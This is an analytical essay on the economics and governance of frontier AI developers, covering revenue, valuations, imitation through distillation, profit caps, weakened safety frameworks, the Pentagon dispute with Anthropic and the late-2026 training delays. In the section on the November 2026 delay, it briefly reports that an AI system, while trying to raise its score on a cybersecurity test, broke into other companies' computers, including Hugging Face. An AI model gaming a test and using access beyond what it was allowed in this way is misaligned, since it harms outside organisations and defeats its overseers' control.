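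The value of outside checks is less certain. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and also depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of a law. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* suggests that monitoring may improve results more than explicit threats do. But certification did not noticeably improve Responsible Care, and Resources for the Future's *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* reports that only 6 of the 14 studies it reviewed found benefits. Checks probably help most when they measure the harm itself and a bad result has consequences. Li (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment*, found that differences in programme design help explain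 why twenty years of studies reached such different conclusions.

Shared reputation explains why firms join a code better than it explains whether they obey it. Chemical companies joined Responsible Care to repair their industry's image, which they could do without reducing their emissions. Nuclear operators could not make up for a serious accident with good publicity, so they had to prevent one to protect their reputation. The effect of expulsion is harder to judge, because Responsible Care had not expelled any members when King and Lenox studied it, and nuclear operators who lost their membership would also have lost their insurance.

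None of these studies measures how much a firm could gain by breaking its promise, so none tests the appropriability hypothesis directly. King and Lenox recorded each firm's size, fame and emissions, but not what cutting those emissions would have cost. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger came closer. They reasoned that Responsible Care would cost a firm less if the law already required its plants to cut much of their pollution, and used this to help predict which firms would join. They did not examine whether members that could save more money by ignoring the code were more likely to ignore it.

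## How much of AI's value its developers can capture

The sums at stake are easier to find for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, than for the firms that signed industry codes. Anthropic published its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and reporters have obtained many of OpenAI's figures. Korzekwa expected AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The figures only partly support this. Both companies' revenue has grown very fast, but they have made little or no profit, and investors are paying mostly for expected future earnings.

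### Revenue, losses and valuations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), and $13.5 billion according to a later article, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The figures probably differ because the lower one leaves out stock-based pay and similar costs.

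| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating result | loss of $0.6 billion | loss of $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.6 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |

Anthropic would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. OpenAI is much further from profit. It lost about $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Zhang (2026) reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 42 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in early 2026. Its gross profit in the first quarter was $2.2 billion, while it spent $8.6 billion on research and development.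 Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use $45 billion in cash this year, 80 percent more than it forecast in January, and that its revenue stopped growing in October and November.

Investors nevertheless valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in its $81 billion share offering, the largest ever. A company's valuation is what investors will pay today for all the profit they expect it to make, discounted for delay and risk. If they want a return of 10 percent a year, a company worth $1.5 trillion has to earn $150 billion a year forever, or about $240 billion a year if the profits start in five years. Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter was equivalent to about $10 billion a year. The valuation could also reflect a one-in-ten chance that the company will be worth $15 trillion and a nine-in-ten chance that it will be worth nothing.

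A valuation can therefore change greatly while profit stays the same. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares stood about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That added some $675 billion to the company's value in about two weeks. Investors' growing optimism also caused most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge for the higher value of notes that their holders could convert into shares.

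Investors' expectations may be badly wrong. In slides published by NYU Stern, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran calls bankers' estimate of a $22 trillion potential market for Elon Musk's xAI "more hallucination than estimate". But expected profit still tempts a company, because it has to decide whether to go ahead before it knows the outcome. Shareholders can also sell shares at prices that reflect expected profit, long before the company earns it. Two days before the offering, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing holders to sell 23.6 million shares, worth about $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion at the expected price.

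### What protects a developer's revenue

Secrecy protects AI models better than it protected EMI's scanner. Customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive only its answers, not its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so they cannot take the model apart as they could a scanner.

Scale also helps developers capture value. Anthropic reported that it pays significantly more for computing power on short-term contracts than on multi-year ones. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which few newcomers could match. OpenAI's main advantage is distribution, since ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers. Business customers tend to stay and spend more, at least while the market is growing. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic's existing customers were increasing their spending by at least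 40 percent a year.

The value of a developer's data is hard to separate from that of its secret methods. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates how long a developer benefits from everything it carries over from one model to the next, including data, methods and infrastructure. By its estimate, when a new release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, that lead shrinks by 39 to 50 percent a year. The lead is a real advantage, but a much weaker one than a drug company has with fifteen years left on a patent.

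### Cheaper models and fast imitation

An individual model loses its commercial value much faster. Zhang, Zhang and Xu followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from many developers. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96 percent within a year. Newer models from other developers took roughly four fifths of what it lost. By their formula, a model that cost $1 billion to develop and earned a 60 percent margin on sales would need sales running at $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion a year four weeks after launch to pay for itself.

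OpenRouter's data probably overstate how fast models lose customers, because its buyers can switch by changing one line of code. The data also exclude large companies with negotiated contracts. The speed varies by task. Frontier models lost half their share in programming within nine weeks and in role-play within seven months, but they lost none in translation.

Prices have also fallen quickly. The median price of a million tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released eleven weeks later. Luna cost a fifth as much and beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 benchmarks. At the end of July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by another 80 percent.

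Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked at the cheapest model for each level of performance and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to the models people used most and found a slower fall of about 71 percent a year, or a factor of three to four.

Falling prices need not reduce profits, because costs have also fallen. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold fall each year to better algorithms alone, and some of the rest to better hardware. Customers also keep moving to stronger models, and the cost of running the best ones rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million, or 3 to 4 percent of its revenue.

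Competition from open-weight models limits what developers can charge. Anyone can download and run these models, so the companies that host them compete on price and cannot charge much more than their costs. In November 2025, open models offered the best value at low and middle levels of performance, while closed models reached the highest scores. The best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones, so a developer can charge a high price mainly for abilities that open models do not yet have.

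Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, shortens that period. Arrow pointed out that using an invention reveals part of the information in it, and a model reveals some with every answer. At GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens, a rival could buy five million answers of 2,000 tokens each for $300,000. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions. The copy would be worse than the original, and the rival would still have to pay for its own training. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way, but they cannot easily tell who is doing it. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found had broken its usage policies, though that figure covers violations of every kind.

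Developers have reason to hurry even when they cannot hold on to a model's value, because rapid imitation makes it expensive for one of them to stop alone. A developer's revenue depends on being among the first with each new ability, so rivals can compete for most of the value. Based on OpenRouter's figures, a developer that released nothing for a year while its rivals continued would probably keep less than a fifth of its best model's share, even after allowing for what its own newer models would have taken. A joint pause would cost each developer much less. But the model that Zhang and colleagues built implies that if only the closed developers stopped, they would still lose customers to open-weight models, though more slowly.

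### What users gain

Most people who use AI pay little or nothing for it, so revenue is a poor measure of its total value. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American users gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, beyond what they paid, while the main companies earned about $7 billion from it in the United States. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes these figures. Collis calculated that consumers received about 93 percent of the gains.

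Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, repeated the exercise with about 1,900 users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500, chosen at random. From the share who refused each sum, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that makes $172 billion a year. They compare this with $14.2 billion of revenue, so the companies' share of the total is

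14.2 / (172 + 14.2) = 7.6 percent

This estimate is very rough. The $14.2 billion is a forecast of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, but the $172 billion covers only American users, which makes the companies' share look too large. Leaving out sales to businesses makes that share look too small, and OpenAI's president said in November that businesses now account for most of its revenue. The calculation also leaves out what those businesses gain from AI and any harm to other people.

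The total depends heavily on a minority of enthusiastic users. Half would give up AI for a month for $11.48 or less, while 12 percent refused even $500. If everyone valued it at that median, the total would be only $16 billion a year. The median is the wrong number for calculating a total, but the difference shows how much the total depends on a few hundred answers, which were hypothetical because nobody actually had to give up ChatGPT.

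Revenue is also different from profit. By Nordhaus's measure, which counts only profit above a normal return, OpenAI's share is currently negative. But companies may be collecting a growing share of AI's value as revenue. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts consumers' gains at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58 percent in a year, while Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold. Much of that revenue came from businesses, whose gains nobody has measured in the same way.

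When firms capture only a small share of a technology's benefits, economists usually expect them to invest too little. Zhang and colleagues reached that conclusion about AI. In their analysis, for every dollar of benefit that a better AI model gives buyers beyond what they pay, its developer takes about 75 cents of profit from rivals. By their measure, the race would be too fast only if the profit taken from rivals exceeded that benefit to buyers. But they did not count harm to outsiders, and a developer that ignores such harm can move too fast even if it captures little of the benefit.

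### Chips, clouds, models and applications

Developers keep only part of the money that customers spend on AI. A programmer may pay for a coding application, whose maker buys access to a model. The model's developer rents computers from a cloud company, which buys chips from a firm such as Nvidia. Any of these companies may end up with most of the profit.

So far, a large part of developers' revenue has gone to their suppliers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 percent of its revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. Part of this paid for research and training, so the figure overstates what it costs to serve customers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company. That was more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

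Cloud companies also stand between developers and their customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that lasting profits usually go to whoever owns the infrastructure that everyone else needs. Its examples were Cisco and Amazon Web Services in the internet era and the owners of phone masts in the mobile era. These examples are selective, since Google and Facebook made fortunes from services that ran on the internet's infrastructure.

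Application makers also have some bargaining power, because they can switch models quickly. On the OpenRouter marketplace, a new frontier model typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of being listed. Model developers have responded by expanding into computing infrastructure and applications. Anthropic is building its own computing infrastructure, and both companies sell coding tools. Google already makes chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications.

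If suppliers keep most of the money, a model developer gives up less by holding back. But the suppliers then have a strong interest in the developer buying more from them, and they may own part of the developer, as Microsoft owns part of OpenAI.

### The size of the prize

A small share of AI's value could be a large sum. Suppose that AI eventually adds $10 trillion a year to the world's output and developers keep 2 percent as profit. Each year they would earn $200 billion, about three times what Philipson and Jena estimated the innovators behind HIV drugs would ever receive. A developer that kept 1.5 percent would earn the $150 billion a year needed to justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's high valuation therefore doesn't prove that AI's value is unusually easy to capture, because investors may just expect the total to be very large.

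The value a company captures from a technology also matters more if it has no other business. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so DuPont could give them up without changing much. Anthropic and OpenAI earn almost all their revenue from AI models and products built on them. Google and Microsoft could survive without frontier models, though they might fear losing their older businesses to a rival that had them.

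### Limits on profit and control

Several arrangements are meant to weaken the link between AI's success and its owners' wealth. OpenAI adopted the best known in 2019, when it created a company controlled by its non-profit parent and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

A cap of this kind affects only extreme outcomes. An investor who puts in $1 billion for a one-in-ten chance of a $20 billion return has an expected return of $2 billion with or without the cap. If the investor instead has a one-in-a-hundred chance of $1 trillion, the cap cuts the expected return from $10 billion to $1 billion. The cap therefore mainly discourages investors from gambling on total dominance, and does very little to curb ordinary commercial haste.

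OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, and the power to appoint the board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI but not when there were many. The foundation now gains from moderate success too, and the other shareholders gain more from extreme success because their earnings are no longer limited. The change also made it easier for OpenAI to raise money.

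The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would be a developer's promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. If a company promised half of any profit above 1 percent of world output, and world output were $120 trillion, it would pay nothing until its yearly profit passed $1.2 trillion. That is eight times the yearly profit that would justify Anthropic's valuation at the offering. A firm could sign at little cost today, but for the same reason the promise would hardly affect its decisions over the next few years. If all the leading developers signed, the clause would reduce the largest profits a developer could keep, and so the reward for reaching them first, but someone would still have to enforce it against a company that had become the richest in history.

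Public benefit status changes what directors may do more than what they want to do. According to Anthropic's filing, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's lasting benefit. They can therefore turn down profit for safety with less fear that shareholders will sue. But the law doesn't specify how to strike this balance, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, so members of the public who are harmed cannot.

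Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its board. This gives people who would not profit from going ahead a strong influence over the decision, though it does not reduce the profit itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

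A company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders also holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. This protects the founders from investors who might replace them for being too cautious or for being reckless. The special share pays nothing, but the founders also own ordinary shares. Fortune reported in October that each had pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. That weakens the motive to get rich, though a founder with plans for the donated money may want the company to succeed just as much.

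Whoever controls these companies has to pay for the computing power they have ordered. Anthropic's commitments of $895 billion equal about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI has promised to buy about $665 billion of computing power by 2030, according to Zhang's article on its finances. That is also about thirteen years of revenue at its current rate. If either company stopped releasing models for long, its income would shrink while many of these payments fell due. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which is enough to get through a pause of some months but not to meet its commitments without growing.

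## What AI developers' own restraints show

Frontier developers have promised many kinds of restraint since 2023. Some of these promises require little more than a written report, while others could make a company lose its place in the market. This variation is useful because the studies of industry codes did not record what a firm could gain by cheating. But the record is short and covers only a few companies that react to one another, so it cannot support the kind of statistics that exist for chemical plants.

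### Scoring the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' weights from theft and reporting what the models can and cannot do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

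The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent and Apple last with 13.3 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports are too low to produce that figure.) They did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with 92.2 percent, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically.

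These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose this gets no credit. Publishing a document earns full credit, even if the company would have published it anyway.

The companies with the most at stake did best. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The simplest version of the appropriability hypothesis predicts the opposite. But none of the eight commitments required a company to give up a product, and some hardly applied to firms that build few models of their own.

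The individual indicators are weak evidence that cost matters. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also good advertising, while only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from its own staff. But cost is not the whole explanation, because half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is cheap to do.

A promise that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 could cost them far more. Sixteen developers told the British and South Korean governments that they would not develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists others that joined later. The signatories also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would decide when a risk was too high. When these came due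 in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

More companies have published frameworks since. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted twelve companies with one by March 2026, including Anthropic, which wrote the first. But publishing a framework requires little restraint, because each company sets its own limit for intolerable risk and decides whether a model has reached it. A company can therefore keep its promise on paper without ever holding back a model.

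### Pledges on military use

Google made its pledge on weapons when keeping it cost very little. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. The company then promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Leaked emails suggested managers had hoped Maven would grow from $15 million to $250 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the parent company's revenue. Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the necessary certifications.

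Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. This was still less than 0.1 percent of Google's annual revenue, so immediate profit is a weak explanation for dropping the pledge unless the company expected much larger contracts to follow. Google may also have expected less of a staff revolt than in 2018, and so a smaller penalty for breaking the norm.

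OpenAI had deleted an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules earlier, in January 2024, though it continued to forbid customers to develop weapons with its models. A spokesperson said there were "national security use cases that align with our mission", and OpenAI was already working on cybersecurity with the Pentagon's research agency. That December it agreed to supply AI for the defence company Anduril's anti-drone systems.

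OpenAI changed its rules a year before the Trump administration took office, so pressure from that administration cannot have caused the change. Neither company argued that military AI had become less dangerous. Both gave reasons for taking part that would have applied equally well when they made their original promises, except that the technology had since become useful to armies.

### Promises that depend on rivals

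Companies also weakened their safety frameworks with clauses that release them if competitors do not hold back. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

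Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the model for most of the other frameworks, has contained such a clause from the start. The clause was narrow at first, and each of the two major revisions made it easier for Anthropic to go ahead:

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the stronger safeguards |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
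| October 2024 | If a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Whenever it lacks a clear lead and cannot confirm that its rivals have strong safeguards |

Under the first two versions, Anthropic presented itself as bound to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and the clause about rivals was an exception in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made that exception the general policy. The company promised to maintain its existing protections whatever others did, but it turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In April Anthropic clarified that it, like any company, remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

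Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, tests had not shown clearly whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. An executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

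The replacement excuse holds that abstaining achieves nothing, but Anthropic went further and argued that it could do harm, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. In Gan's model, however, one laboratory's restraint modestly reduces the risk of catastrophe, though Gan left out the safety research that the laboratory might have done. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a cautious developer's research at the frontier prevents more harm than its participation in the race causes, and nobody has measured either amount.

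Anthropic twice loosened its commitments just as they were about to become demanding, which gives some reason for suspicion. In May 2025, about a week before it first had to apply its stricter security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people the standard had to stop. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main threats did not depend on theft by them. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Two weeks later its new policy removed both the threshold and that obligation. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it had not ignored the issue.

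Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive. They thought Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would not honour. They also say the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a costly pause. With leaded petrol, too, profit undermined restraint by weakening the evidence for it. Under the new policy Anthropic can admit that a risk is high and go ahead, which makes it easier to be honest about the risk but also easier to proceed despite it.

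Mowshowitz was less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises, and noted that it had abandoned a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Many people had understood the pledge as binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them. A company that gains trust from a promise it can revise at will gives up very little in return, as chemical companies did when they joined Responsible Care.

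### The Pentagon dispute

Two days after revising its safety policy, Anthropic held to a different restraint, with much more serious consequences for the company. It was already doing classified work for the Pentagon under one of the $200 million contracts. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) recounts.

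In early March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the American supply chain, under an authority normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that this put the contract at risk. The contract was worth only about 0.3 percent of what Anthropic now earns in a year, at its third-quarter rate. The larger danger was that the Pentagon wanted to stop all its suppliers from dealing with Anthropic. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* mentions the fear that the company could become "an industry pariah" and lose customers well beyond defence.

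Here the government imposed a penalty for keeping a norm, whereas the penalty P in the decision rule for firms applies to breaking one. No model of rival companies predicts such a penalty, because in those models the pressure to go ahead comes from competitors.

The courts have not settled the matter. Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the designation on 26 March. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which rests on a different law (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026). In August, Lin permanently blocked the first designation. She found that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" of its views (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A week later, a Pentagon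 official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026).

Anthropic had lost much of the business by then. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and that the department had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June.

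OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. Anthropic kept to its two exceptions even though it could now see that its refusal would not keep AI out of the Pentagon. The large companies had similarly held back on face recognition after Clearview appeared. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic's stand may have helped to set a norm if those terms are as strict as its own, but the Pentagon only found a more accommodating supplier if they are looser.

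The two companies were offered contracts of the same size, so the amount of money cannot explain why they behaved differently. The refusal also brought Anthropic some reward, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days of the break. Nobody can say how much of Anthropic's later growth came from this publicity, but twelvefold growth in a year suggests that the dispute did the business no lasting harm.

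### Holding models back

A developer that limits a release loses some sales but can continue its research. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to generate propaganda and spam. It released larger versions over nine months and then the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had built a copy. OpenAI had no product to sell, so it gave up hardly any income.

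Claude Mythos Preview was a far more valuable model. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and said it could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave access only to selected companies and organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

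Developers can charge the most for abilities that open-weight models do not yet have, so a developer that withholds its strongest model from most customers gives up revenue in the months when the model could earn the most. But it can still sell access to selected customers and use the model itself, for instance to build the next one. Restricting access also protects the developer's lead, because rivals have fewer answers to copy through distillation. A limited release therefore does little to slow a race between developers, though it may do a good deal to prevent misuse.

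### The delay of November 2026

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken the more unusual step of delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which lists the main purposes as better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", a phrase also quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

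Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The OpenRouter sales data allow a rough estimate of the market share a delay would lose. If a typical frontier model loses half its share in twelve weeks at a constant percentage rate, it would lose about 29 percent of its share in six more weeks without a successor. The actual loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic can still improve and sell the models it has.

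Anthropic's six-week delay seems to help the world much less than it hurts the company. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its staff will know more in January than they would have known in November, and the company will make up some of the lost time.

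A second measure may matter more than the postponed training run, which happens only once. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later ones (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The repeated waits slow the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. Lifland estimates that keeping them up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. So far the wait is an experiment, and Anthropic can end it.

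The company also moved staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that dozens of technical employees had already left model-building teams to work indefinitely on safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. Because the company competes fiercely for researchers, this could prove the biggest sacrifice of the three measures, and it is harder to reverse than a change of date.

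Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of about $105 billion at the offer price. Shareholders may have thought that a safer company would be worth more, or that the law Amodei proposed in the essay would slow its rivals too. But Nolan also mentions rumours the weekend before that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have raised the price by themselves. One morning's trading in a new and volatile share is weak evidence of how investors viewed the announcement.

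OpenAI had paused training earlier in the year after an AI system, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test, broke into the computers of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Temporary pauses leave outsiders to guess when the next one will come and what a company will do with the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic's delay in November was not fully predictable or verifiable, because it became public only after it had begun, and Anthropic itself will decide in January whether its security and alignment have improved enough.

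### Profit, rivalry, government or evidence

One argument that profit erodes restraint is that AI companies kept promises that required little sacrifice. They published reports, gave up a modest contract and postponed a training run. But Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the one promise that might have stopped a company's main business, before it had required any sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes this case, and notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the pledge. Investors valued it at $380 billion when it dropped the pledge.

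What happened next fits the profit explanation less well. By late November Anthropic was worth about four times as much again, and it had public shareholders to satisfy. It then accepted the delay in pretraining, which its policy did not require. If the amount at stake were decisive, Anthropic should not have become more cautious at that point. A defender of the profit explanation could reply that six weeks is short, and that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford the delay more easily than one that still needs the money.

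Rivalry explains the safety frameworks better than private capture of value does. In its current policy, Anthropic promises that, when it is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A developer with a secure lead could expect to keep more of the technology's value than one in a close race. If the private share alone eroded restraint, the promise should be weakest when Anthropic is ahead, but it is strictest then. This fits Gan's result that a sole owner would go as slowly as a common rule requires, and it fits the distinction between capturing value and competing for it.

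The promise has not been tested, and it would be easy to escape. It applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which it will seldom have when the leading developers are a few months apart. Companies also have a reason to blame their rivals, because saying they would stop if others did sounds better than saying they would lose money by stopping, although in a close race both may be true.

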